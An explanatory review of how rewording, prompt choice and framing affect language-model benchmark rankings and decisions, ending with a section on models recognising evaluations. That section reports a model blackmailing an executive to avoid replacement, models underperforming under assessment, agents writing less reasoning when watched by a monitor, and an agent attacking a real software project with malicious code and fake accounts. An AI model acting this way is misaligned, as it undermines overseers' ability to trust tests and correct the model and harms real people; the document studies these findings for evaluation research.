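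Thomas and Thomas report apparent interactions of this kind among their paraphrased theorems. When the paraphrases reversed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o made no errors and tied for first among nine models, while Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% and came seventh. When the paraphrases spelled out a definition, Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. Across all pairs of paraphrase types, Kendall's tau between the models' rankings ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. Chance may explain some of these changes in rank, because the two smallest types contain only 24 and 26 paraphrases, and 16.7% of 24 is four answers.

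### Paraphrased questions

The strongest evidence for stable rankings appears to come from Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, which reports a rank correlation (tau) above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) almost certainly produced these paraphrases, since their *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* gives the same total and the same correlation. Both totals also appear to be off by one, because Lunardi and colleagues' counts for the six benchmarks add up to 264,760.

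Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU. They kept the prompt template, the options and their order the same. They then picked one of the six versions of each question at random, calculated the accuracy of 34 models, and repeated this 1,000 times. Kendall's tau between the ranking by median accuracy and the ranking on the original questions was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

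This design favours stable rankings. Each question gets its own random wording, so effects on individual questions tend to cancel. About a sixth of the questions keep their original wording. The models also differed widely in average accuracy, from 87% to 24%. The six weakest had almost identical scores, probably because they chose the same option number nearly every time.

Tau can also stay above 0.9 when many neighbouring models swap places. Thirty-four models make 561 pairs. If the first model swapped with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, 17 pairs would change order and tau would still be (544 − 17)/561, or about 0.94. The result therefore does not establish that the top five models kept their order, especially since their average accuracies all lay between 83% and 87%.

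The answers themselves were less stable, with models giving at least two different answers across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of questions. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the first and last paraphrases, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overestimate how well models generalise.

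Faulty paraphrases could also explain part of the drop. As a check on quality, Lunardi and colleagues showed that the number of distinct answers models gave rose with the number of paraphrases. But adding a paraphrase, faithful or not, can never reduce the number of distinct answers. They also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments, which could spoil questions in HellaSwag, where the options are possible continuations of a passage. A fault like this would lower most models' scores together, so it could exaggerate the drop in accuracy without changing the ranking.

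### New questions and harder tests

Paul predicts that rankings will survive if a variant of a test preserves its structure, and that scores will collapse if the structure changes. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. They fell less between two versions of SWE-bench, from 93.9% on Verified to 77.8% on Pro, and the ranking stayed the same.

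Both successors contain new tasks, so neither is a reformulation. A lower score on a harder test does not show that the earlier score was wrong, and scores near zero can hardly rank models. A proper test of Paul's prediction would require deciding, before seeing the scores, which variants preserve the structure. The SWE-bench result does suggest that a ranking can survive a much larger change than a paraphrase.

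Paul concludes that a ranking needs only reliability, while a claim about capability also needs validity. This is right if the ranking is used only to compare models on a certain set of questions. But people usually infer more from it, such as that the top model is the best programmer. The hypothetical coding benchmark built from a tutorial site would not support that conclusion, however stable its ranking. A ranking can also hide differences in sensitivity to wording. Paul describes two models that both score 100% but differ about 40-fold in sensitivity to paraphrases.

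### More and less specific prompts

Rankings were less stable when researchers changed the prompt for a whole task. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to summarise 850 EU legal documents using three prompts. One was a bare instruction, another added a role and some context, and the most specific asked for four sections modelled on the reference summaries. The overall score averaged two measures of similarity to the reference and one of factual correctness. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

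If the 15 models were spread evenly over a range of 0.242, they would be only 0.017 apart, so a change of 0.034 could move a model past two others. Some of the change was common to all the models and did not affect their order, since the average score rose by 0.021 from the least to the most specific prompt. The rest differed between models and changed the ranking. Tau between the rankings averaged 0.68, so about 17 of the 105 pairs changed order between two prompts, and individual models moved by up to seven places. Most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking, where scores were closest, while the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

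These results reflect more than the effect of paraphrasing, because the most specific prompt also revealed how the reference summaries were organised and favoured models that follow formatting instructions well. The order of many neighbouring models was also already uncertain. In the full summarisation ranking of 39 models, only 18% of neighbouring pairs differed by more than sampling error. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading their rankings as broad tiers.

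Newer models show similar instability on an open-ended task. In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, described imaginary alien creatures. Three model judges counted how many of ten features, such as movement and reproduction, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the median Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.75, and only 2 of 30 comparisons reached 0.9. A model's score on the 0-to-10 scale typically differed by 1.21 points between two wordings.

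Chance contributed to the disagreement between rankings, since each model wrote only ten descriptions for each rewording. If the scores of those descriptions varied as much as they did under the benchmark's basic prompt, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about half a point. The wording therefore probably had a real effect, but the rankings would have agreed more closely if each model had written more descriptions.

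### Prompts chosen to favour a model

A developer who tries many prompts can report the one that suits its model best. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied how much this matters for six embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. The user can give an embedding model an instruction describing the task, and the researchers had three language models write about 40 different instructions for each of 11 datasets.

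With the default instructions, the model bge-large ranked fifth. It rose to third when it used its best instruction on each dataset and the other models kept their defaults. When one model used its best instructions and all the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which ranked last by default. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen treat this last case as an upper limit, because contributors to the public leaderboard choose instructions only for their own models. But a company that publishes its own comparison with competitors may choose the instructions for every model.

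Selecting prompts can have a large effect even when a typical change of prompt has little effect. Suppose a model's scores across prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its score on the best of 40 prompts will then be about 4.3 points above its average. If an evaluator also uses the worst of 40 prompts for an equally variable competitor, the gap between the two models shifts by about 8.6 points.

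Choosing a better prompt can be fair. The default instructions gave bge-large and its relatives unusually low scores on several datasets, so part of bge-large's rise may correct an underestimate. For most of the models, though, the published score was above the median for the instructions tested. An evaluator can avoid both problems by fixing a set of prompts in advance and using all of them for every model.

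### When to expect a reversal

These studies conflict less than their correlations suggest, because they differ in how far apart the models' scores were and how much rewording could shift those gaps. If rewording shifts the gap between two models by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, it will reverse a 1-point lead about 31% of the time but a 5-point lead only about 0.6% of the time. A benchmark can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still fail to identify the best model.

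This is a problem because people often want to compare the leading models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that the top systems have nearly identical scores on many widely used benchmarks. A tau calculated over 34 models of very different strength is little help in choosing between the top two. An evaluator would learn more from the share of wordings under which each one wins.

How much the gap between models shifts depends on the kind of reformulation. The effects of paraphrasing each question separately tend to cancel out over many questions, while those of a new template or task instruction do not. This may be why the rankings in *MÖVE* changed more than rankings on paraphrased questions did, although *MÖVE* also used different models and a different task. *Brittlebench* also found that changes meant to preserve meaning can change how models rank.

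Model rankings can differ more between two benchmarks meant to test the same skill than between two wordings of one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues compared two cybersecurity benchmarks in which models score the severity of software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks' rankings of the same ten models had a tau of only 0.29, and models moved by up to five places. Averaging over paraphrases of either benchmark would not necessarily bring the rankings closer together.

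### Whether a test measures the same thing in every model

A ranking can stay the same when questions are reworded even if the test measures different things in different models. Schmon, in *Measuring the Ruler*, argues that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's capability only when someone has validated the benchmark for that system. One model may solve programming problems by working them out, while another has trained on many similar problems. The same score then supports different conclusions about how each model will do on unfamiliar work.

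Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument about giving AI systems tests designed for people. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate the questions in a human test for a particular population, so a language model's score means the same thing as a person's only if the questions reflect the same trait in the model. Comparing the two scores requires measurement invariance.

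One example is a questionnaire item about whether someone is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, meaning the trait explained 0.60², or 36%, of the variance in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%.

This shows that GPT-4's answers did not follow the human pattern, but the comparison is imperfect because the human figure describes differences between people, while GPT-4's describes random variation between runs of one model. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputed. Giving the questionnaire to many different models would match the human study more closely, though researchers would have to decide which models make up a representative sample.

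Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between language models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions but 303 chemistry questions. Raising a model's law score by 10 percentage points would add about 176 correct answers, enough to offset a 58-point drop in chemistry. Training on law could raise the overall score without increasing the model's general intelligence, so two models with equal general intelligence could have different expected scores.

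That violates measurement invariance if MMLU is meant to measure general intelligence. If the score only summarises knowledge of this mix of subjects, a model that has learned more law should score higher. Giving every subject equal weight would reduce the influence of law, but it wouldn't remove differences in what developers trained their models on.

Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, citing image-recognition research in which models' accuracy changed on newly collected test sets but their order stayed much the same. They add that rankings are stable only when the models have trained on the same data. That claim is too strong for paraphrases, because Lunardi and colleagues found stable rankings among models from many developers. It is more plausible for entirely new tests, where training on material similar to the test can help one model much more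 than another.

### The structure of a leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to examine what its benchmarks measure. The leaderboard combines six benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They tested six explanations of why models that answer one question correctly tend to answer others correctly, each based on a set of factors, or underlying abilities.

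| Structure | Abilities assumed | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| General factor | One for all six benchmarks | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One general ability that acts through one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One per benchmark, related to one another | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | One general, plus an unrelated one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
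| Correlated bifactor | One general, plus related ones per benchmark | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Lower misfit means that the structure better reproduces the correlations between questions. The last column measures how well the structure distinguishes correct from incorrect answers it was not fitted to, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correlated bifactor structure fits best but predicts poorly, probably because it is flexible enough to fit accidental patterns. Hardy and colleagues prefer the simpler bifactor structure. Under that structure, two models can have the same score on every benchmark but different combinations of general and specific ability.

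Even with this structure, some pairs of questions were more closely related than the abilities could explain, which psychometricians call local dependence. Two questions that share a quirk some models handle well provide less evidence about ability than two independent questions would. The benchmark labels were also an incomplete guide to which questions belonged together, since the more flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

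Hardy and colleagues then used generalizability theory to divide the variance in scores by source. Differences between the benchmarks' average scores accounted for 43.1%, the contributor of a model for 8.6%, its architecture for 4.2%, and its type of tuning and deployment for 1.9%. They describe the contributor's share as about 9% of "rank-relevant variance". However, the total includes the differences between the benchmarks' average scores, which cannot change the order of models scored on the same benchmarks. Without them, the contributor's share is about 15%.

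"Contributor" is a category in the leaderboard's records that captures who submitted a model, how well they documented it, and unrecorded differences in training, so its share of the variance is not a measure of bias. A team that trains better models adds to the contributor variance. Hardy and colleagues point out that this variance is noise for someone studying architectures but informative for someone studying training methods. It is also informative for a user who only wants the best model.

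When Hardy and colleagues instead ranked the models by estimated general ability, controlling for contributor and tuning, the new ranking had a tau of 0.66 with the original. Only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The researchers attribute this to noise in the leaderboard. But the new ranking measures general ability rather than average performance, so a model could also lose its place because its strengths were specific to certain benchmarks. Without an outside test of the models, the change does not show which ranking is better.

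This analysis also does not show how rewording affects rankings, because Hardy and colleagues gave the models only one wording of each question. Awkward wording may have made some questions harder or contributed to the dependence between questions, but these data cannot separate the effect of wording from that of content. They also fitted each structure to all the models together instead of comparing groups of models, so they did not test measurement invariance.

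To test both, researchers could give several developers' models the same questions in several wordings, estimate each model's ability from separate questions, and compare models of equal ability. If the scores of one developer's models consistently fell more than those of equally able models when the wording changed, the benchmark would favour some developers over others. The overall ranking might not reveal this if most models' scores were too far apart for the models to change places.

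## Framing of choices and value questionnaires

Most of the questions discussed so far have a correct answer, so an evaluator can tell which of two conflicting responses is wrong. Questions such as which patient to treat first, or whether to remove an offensive post, may have no agreed answer. For these, the main evidence that a person or a language model has a preference is that the choice stays the same across different descriptions of the options. Psychologists have studied such choices for decades by changing the framing, the perspective from which they ask a question.

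### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981).

| Framing | Sure option | Risky option | Share choosing the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
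| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

The two rows describe the same outcomes. Each student saw only one version, so no one gave conflicting answers. But the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other framing.

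Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the way people value gains and losses from a reference point, with each further life saved or lost mattering less than the one before. As an invented example, suppose saving x lives is worth √x and losing x lives is worth −√x. Saving 200 people for sure is then worth 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. Losing 400 people for sure is worth −20, and the gamble is worth two thirds of −√600, or −16.3. Someone who always values outcomes this way would choose the sure option in the first framing and the gamble in the second, so a choice can change with the framing even when the way of evaluating outcomes does not.

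### Description invariance

The principle these students violated is now usually called description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), state it as the requirement that different representations of the same choice problem lead to the same preference. The economist Kenneth Arrow called it extensionality. Tversky and Kahneman consider it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without saying so. They had earlier compared it to vision, where the relative height of two mountains should not appear to change when the observer moves. This comparison is close to the idea of objectivity as invariance.

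Their medical example has more practical consequences than the disease problem. Of 100 lung cancer patients who have surgery, 10 die during or soon after the operation and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, none die during the treatment but only 22 are alive after five years. Radiation was preferred by 18% of respondents who saw these figures as survival rates and 44% of those who saw them as mortality rates. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

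### Information in the choice of frame

A survival rate of 85% and a mortality rate of 15% are logically equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent. This means that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used.

Everyday descriptions often fail this test. People are more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it used to be full. In another experiment, participants describing a research team's record to a manager mentioned successes rather than failures more often when the team was strong. A manager who gives a larger budget to a team described as having "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" may therefore be sensibly inferring what the speaker thinks.

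To see how large such an inference could be, suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and that doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, and the mortality rate for the rest. A patient should then put the chance that a treatment is better than usual at 67% after hearing a survival rate and 25% after hearing a mortality rate. In an experiment the frame carries no such information, because the researcher assigns it at random, but participants may interpret it as they would in conversation. A language model trained on human writing could learn the same association between frame and quality.

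This reply works less well for the disease problem, where both options appear in the same frame. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that nobody has shown why a speaker's talk of lives saved should favour the sure option over the gamble. A different objection may be that the two versions of the problem are not quite neutral reformulations. The sure option mentions only the 200 people who will be saved in one version and only the 400 who will die in the other, while the gamble covers everyone in both. When the psychologist Anton Kühberger described the sure option in full, with 200 people saved and 400 not saved, the framing effect disappeared.

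### Preferences that leave a choice open

McKenzie and colleagues also question whether a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. Someone might think a hat is worth between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. If they buy the hat for $15 after reading one description but decline it at that price after reading another, neither decision conflicts with their values.

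A small improvement to one option can distinguish exact indifference from having no ranking at all. If a person considers two jobs exactly equally good, a slightly higher salary in one should make them prefer it, but if they have no ranking of the jobs, they may still have no preference. An evaluator could adapt this test to a language model whose choice changes with the framing, by making one option slightly better and checking whether the choice then stays the same across framings.

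Values can also conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person in such a conflict should be able to frame the choice from several perspectives and think critically about how they differ. On this view, the student may be reasoning well even if he favours fighting when he thinks as a citizen and staying when he thinks as a son. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez does not apply this defence to simple choices like the disease problem. A practical worry also remains that if the conflict is unresolved, whoever describes the choice may decide its outcome.

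In another of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiments, 150 students made two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and one between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which 73% chose, together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. This second combination is $10 better whatever happens, so neither incomplete nor conflicting values can justify choosing the first. Only 3% of the students chose the better combination, but all of another 86 people did when they saw the two combinations already added up.

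This question has a right answer for anyone who prefers more money to less. Model evaluators could use similar questions, in which one option is better in every respect, to find framing effects that are clearly mistakes.

### What people think of their own inconsistency

Daniel Kahneman later proposed letting people decide whether two versions of a problem differ enough to justify different choices. He and Tversky had reported that people who saw their conflicting answers wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. In a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, of the participants who had answered the disease problem inconsistently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated alike.

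McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate ground beef described as "85% lean" or "15% fat", and 45% rated it differently in the two cases. Only 15% of participants changed an answer when they saw the descriptions side by side, and another 2% did after reading arguments for and against description invariance. But the question asked how lean the beef was compared with other beef on the market, and the choice of description might reveal that. The framing was therefore not neutral, so the different ratings are weak evidence that people lack a stable opinion.

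The same researchers gave people both versions of a disease problem. Among the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the sure option in the version about lives saved and 55% chose it in the version about lives lost. About 20% changed their choice between versions. Those who changed were more likely than the others to call changing reasonable, and arguments again made almost no difference. People may defend an inconsistency because they have just committed it, so their approval does not settle whether it is rational.

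An evaluator could apply Kahneman's proposal to a language model by asking the model whether two framings justify different choices. The model's answer could also depend on how the evaluator framed that question.

### Resistance to framing as a trait

Psychologists already measure resistance to framing as a property of individuals, much as variation across wordings is a property of a model in the concept of accessibility. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a test of adult decision-making that includes such a scale. UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence* gives a sample question about a pesticide that threatens 1,200 endangered animals. One option saves 600 animals for sure, and the other has a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. A matching version would describe the same options as losing 600 animals for sure, or a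 75% chance of losing 400 and a 25% chance of losing all 1,200.

As *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) explains, participants see both versions of 14 such problems, separated by other tasks, and rate their preference from 1 to 6 each time. They score higher on resistance to framing when the average difference between the two ratings is smaller.

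The scale's reliability is moderate. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's results on different questions agree more closely, was 0.62 in the 2007 sample and 0.70 among 214 people tested at age 30. An earlier version for young people had five pairs of questions, which mixed several kinds of framing, and its alpha was 0.30 in one sample and 0.19 in a larger one. Going from 5 to 14 similar pairs would raise an alpha of 0.19 to about 0.40 and one of 0.30 to about 0.55, according to a standard formula, so the greater length probably does not explain the whole improvement. Choosing more similar questions and using a finer response scale may also have helped. However, the 14 problems correlated so weakly with one another among university students in Bulgaria and North America that they may not measure a single trait.

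The evidence on what the scale predicts is mostly indirect. Scores on the whole 2007 test, which also covers skills such as ignoring sunk costs and judging one's own knowledge, correlated at 0.29 with better life outcomes, such as avoiding foreclosure, and at 0.61 with a test of abstract reasoning. Parker and colleagues also found that, among 146 people, scores on the youth test at 19 correlated with scores on the adult test at 30, even after controlling for cognitive ability. These results support the idea of a general decision-making skill, but they do not show that resistance to framing alone predicts anything. *Explaining Adult Age Differences in Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2012) linked a decline in older adults' resistance to framing to a decline in their reasoning ability.

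A high score also does not show that someone has good or even definite preferences. A participant who answered 3 to every question would get a perfect score. A similar measure for language models would therefore need questions where one option is clearly better, so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer.

### Framing in models' decisions

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested language models on 24,070 two-option scenarios from existing datasets. The scenarios involve moral dilemmas, choices about which patient to treat first, US Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between social roles such as parent and employee. The researchers used language models to reframe the scenarios in three ways.

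Value-tinted framing describes the scenario to emphasise one value. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Temporal framing emphasises the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other. Vivid framing describes an option as an action in progress, so "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

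Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority answer counted as its decision. The table gives the flip rate, which is the share of decisions that changed from the original version. The number after the slash is the rate for ordinary paraphrases.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
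| Temporal | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vivid | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

The paper's headline average flip rate of 28.6% is the overall rate for Llama alone; the average for the three models is 27.6%. More importantly, paraphrases alone changed 18% of decisions, averaged over the table. Value-tinted framing clearly had an additional effect and temporal framing had a smaller one, but vivid framing changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

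The size of the shifts is further evidence that value-tinted framing matters. Hwang and colleagues counted a shift as large if a model's probabilities for the two options changed by a total of at least 0.3, for example if one fell from 65% to 50% and the other rose from 35% to 50%. In Llama, 30.5% of decisions changed with a large shift under value-tinted framing, compared with 3.9% under paraphrases. A later table in the paper gives 20.9% instead of 30.5%, which is still far above the paraphrase rate.

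Other models showed the same order of effects. GPT-4o mini changed 30.5% of its decisions under value-tinted framing, 18.8% under temporal framing and 7.3% under vivid framing. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were 40.6%, 31.5% and 15.8%. All these models are small or old by current standards, so their flip rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether the framings were neutral

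Hwang and colleagues say the framings preserve the facts. A model judge rated how well they do this, with averages between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5, and three human annotators gave similar scores. However, the judge was instructed to accept changes of emphasis, and some of the paper's examples change more than emphasis.

In one example, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that threatens human civilisation. The value-tinted version leaves out the cost to the child's family and calls the sacrifice "the one action" that will prevent the disaster, although the original doesn't rule out others. In another example, a politician can spend money on a community's "immediate needs", which the temporal version changes to "enduring needs". That is arguably a different policy. Both examples received full marks for quality.

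The framings also pushed against each model's original choice. The researchers first recorded that choice in the original scenario and then framed the other option more favourably, by emphasising a value that supported it, its short-term effects or its vividness. The flip rate measures how often this push succeeds. Paraphrases don't push in either direction, so part of the difference between the two rates may reflect persuasion. This makes the result for vivid framing more informative, because vivid framing had no more effect than paraphrasing even though it pushed in one direction.

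Temporal framing had its largest effect on the medical scenarios, where it changed 78.8% of Llama's decisions, while paraphrases changed 42.2%. But the short-term version stresses that a patient's condition has immediate consequences, and doctors need to know how urgent each case is to set priorities in an emergency. In an extra experiment with three patients, the paper treats the most urgent case as the correct choice. A model that switched to the patient whose condition now sounded more urgent may have been responding sensibly to a changed question.

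Evidence from inside the models fits this interpretation. The researchers converted the models' intermediate states into the words those states favoured. Under temporal framing, Mistral's words included "immediate" and "instantly", which suggests that the model had encoded the urgency.

The value-tinted results are closer to the conflicts Bermúdez describes. Someone may want both to protect people from dangerous posts and to permit open debate, and a description that emphasises one of these aims can change their decision. A model that changes its decision in such a case may still have both values. The change is a problem for a questionnaire that uses only one framing and reports the result as the model's view on censorship, but it also shows which considerations can change the model's decisions.

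### No preference or several

The flip rate does not distinguish a model without a preference from one whose preference depends on the framing. Here are invented probabilities that three models will choose to remove a post when the framing emphasises safety and when it emphasises debate.

| Model | Safety framing | Debate framing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
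| C | 95% | 5% | 50% |

Model A has a stable preference. Model B has none that this question can detect, although its probabilities are perfectly stable. Model C gives nearly consistent answers within each framing, but they reverse when the framing changes. Averaging over framings would give B and C the same score, while using only one would make C appear strongly for or strongly against removal, depending on which is used. Reporting the results for each framing avoids both problems.

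Chance can also change many decisions when a model is close to undecided. If a model chooses an option with 60% probability on each run, the majority answers in two sets of ten runs will differ about 39% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. At 80%, they will differ about 4% of the time. The paraphrase rates in *Framing Matters* include these chance changes, so they are useful as a baseline but don't isolate the effect of rewording.

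The prompts in the experiment allowed models to answer "tie", which could have helped identify cases where they had no preference. According to the paper, however, the researchers discarded answers other than A and B before calculating the probabilities. Keeping the ties would have shown whether the decisions that changed were mostly ones where the model had answered "tie".

The result for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B particularly needs such a check. The model changed 86.1% of its decisions overall and 86.4% under vivid framing, which had hardly affected the smaller models. A model that chose at random would change only half. In more than half of the vivid cases, the decision changed although the probability of each option moved by less than 15 percentage points, which should happen only if the model was nearly undecided at first. Without a paraphrase baseline for this model, the high flip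 rate could reflect undecided answers or an error in matching the options, so it is poor evidence that larger models are more sensitive to framing.

### Making decisions more stable

Hwang and colleagues also developed a method, VALIGN, to make decisions more stable. It instructs the model to rely on core values instead of urgency, vividness or emotional pull, and it changes the model's internal state in two ways. It adds a direction obtained by asking the model which values it uses to make decisions, and it removes the directions in which temporal and vivid framing had shifted the state.

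VALIGN lowered the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. For Qwen, most of the reduction came from the instruction, since a similar instruction in the system prompt lowered the rate to 22.0% by itself. An instruction to evaluate the options objectively raised the rate to between 50% and 53% for all three models. Two coin tosses differ half the time, so this instruction may have made the choices nearly unrelated to the original ones instead of increasing the effect of framing.

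A lower flip rate after such an intervention does not show that the model already had a settled value, because the intervention may have supplied one. The more stable decisions are also not always more accurate. On the medical scenarios with correct answers, VALIGN raised accuracy by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points. On conflicts between social roles, it raised Qwen's accuracy under all three framings but lowered Llama's by 4.9 to 14.3 points. Mistral's accuracy under value-tinted framing fell by 18.8 points, to 42.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the role conflicts require weighing the obligations attached to each role, which may conflict with the values VALIGN steers the model towards.

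## Requests that look like tests

A company might ask a language model to break into its own practice network or into a competitor's real one. The two prompts could be identical except for the address, but breaking into the competitor's network would be a crime. Unlike a paraphrase, the new address changes whether the consequences are real, which bears on the right response. A model that accepts the first request and refuses the second is therefore behaving well.

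This makes it hard to measure how a model behaves when the stakes are real. Evaluators can't let a model harm people, so they imitate a dangerous situation and use the result to predict what the model would do in a real one. If the model recognises the imitation and acts differently because of it, the test changes the behaviour it was supposed to measure. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so an officer who measured speeds from a marked car would underestimate how fast people usually drive. Taking more measurements from the same car would not help, and rewording a test would not help either if every version still looked like a test.

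Test recognition is a bigger problem for alignment evaluations than for capability evaluations. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, with alignment evaluations, which must establish whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Recognising the test may be all a model needs to get a good result in an alignment evaluation. In a mathematics test, the model still has to solve the problems, so recognition alone cannot raise its score above its ability. It could still fail on purpose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions a small number of demonstrations in which models underperformed under assessment.

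### Recognising a test and reacting to it

Researchers have measured whether models can identify a test when asked, whether they mention unprompted that they might be in one, and whether they act differently when they suspect it. Evidence that a model does one of these things is not evidence that it does the others.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to come from a test. The samples came from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from an evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The transcripts therefore contain clues that a model can use when asked, but this doesn't show that it checks for them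 during other tasks.

In one set of simulated security exercises, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have given the model the idea. But the 2% figure could also understate how often the model suspected a test during the exercises, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

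To show an effect on behaviour, researchers have to compare what models do. In *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They told it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. The difference is large, but the model sorted the runs itself, so whatever made it call a run real, such as a different line of reasoning, might also have made blackmail more likely.

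An experiment that changes the presentation avoids this weakness. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This is an effect of observation on what the agents wrote, not on which actions they chose.

### The UK AISI replay

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting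 it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The institute's August report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, left it uncertain how far the model recognised that they were real. If it attacked them only because it thought they were fictional, learning that they were real should have stopped the attack.

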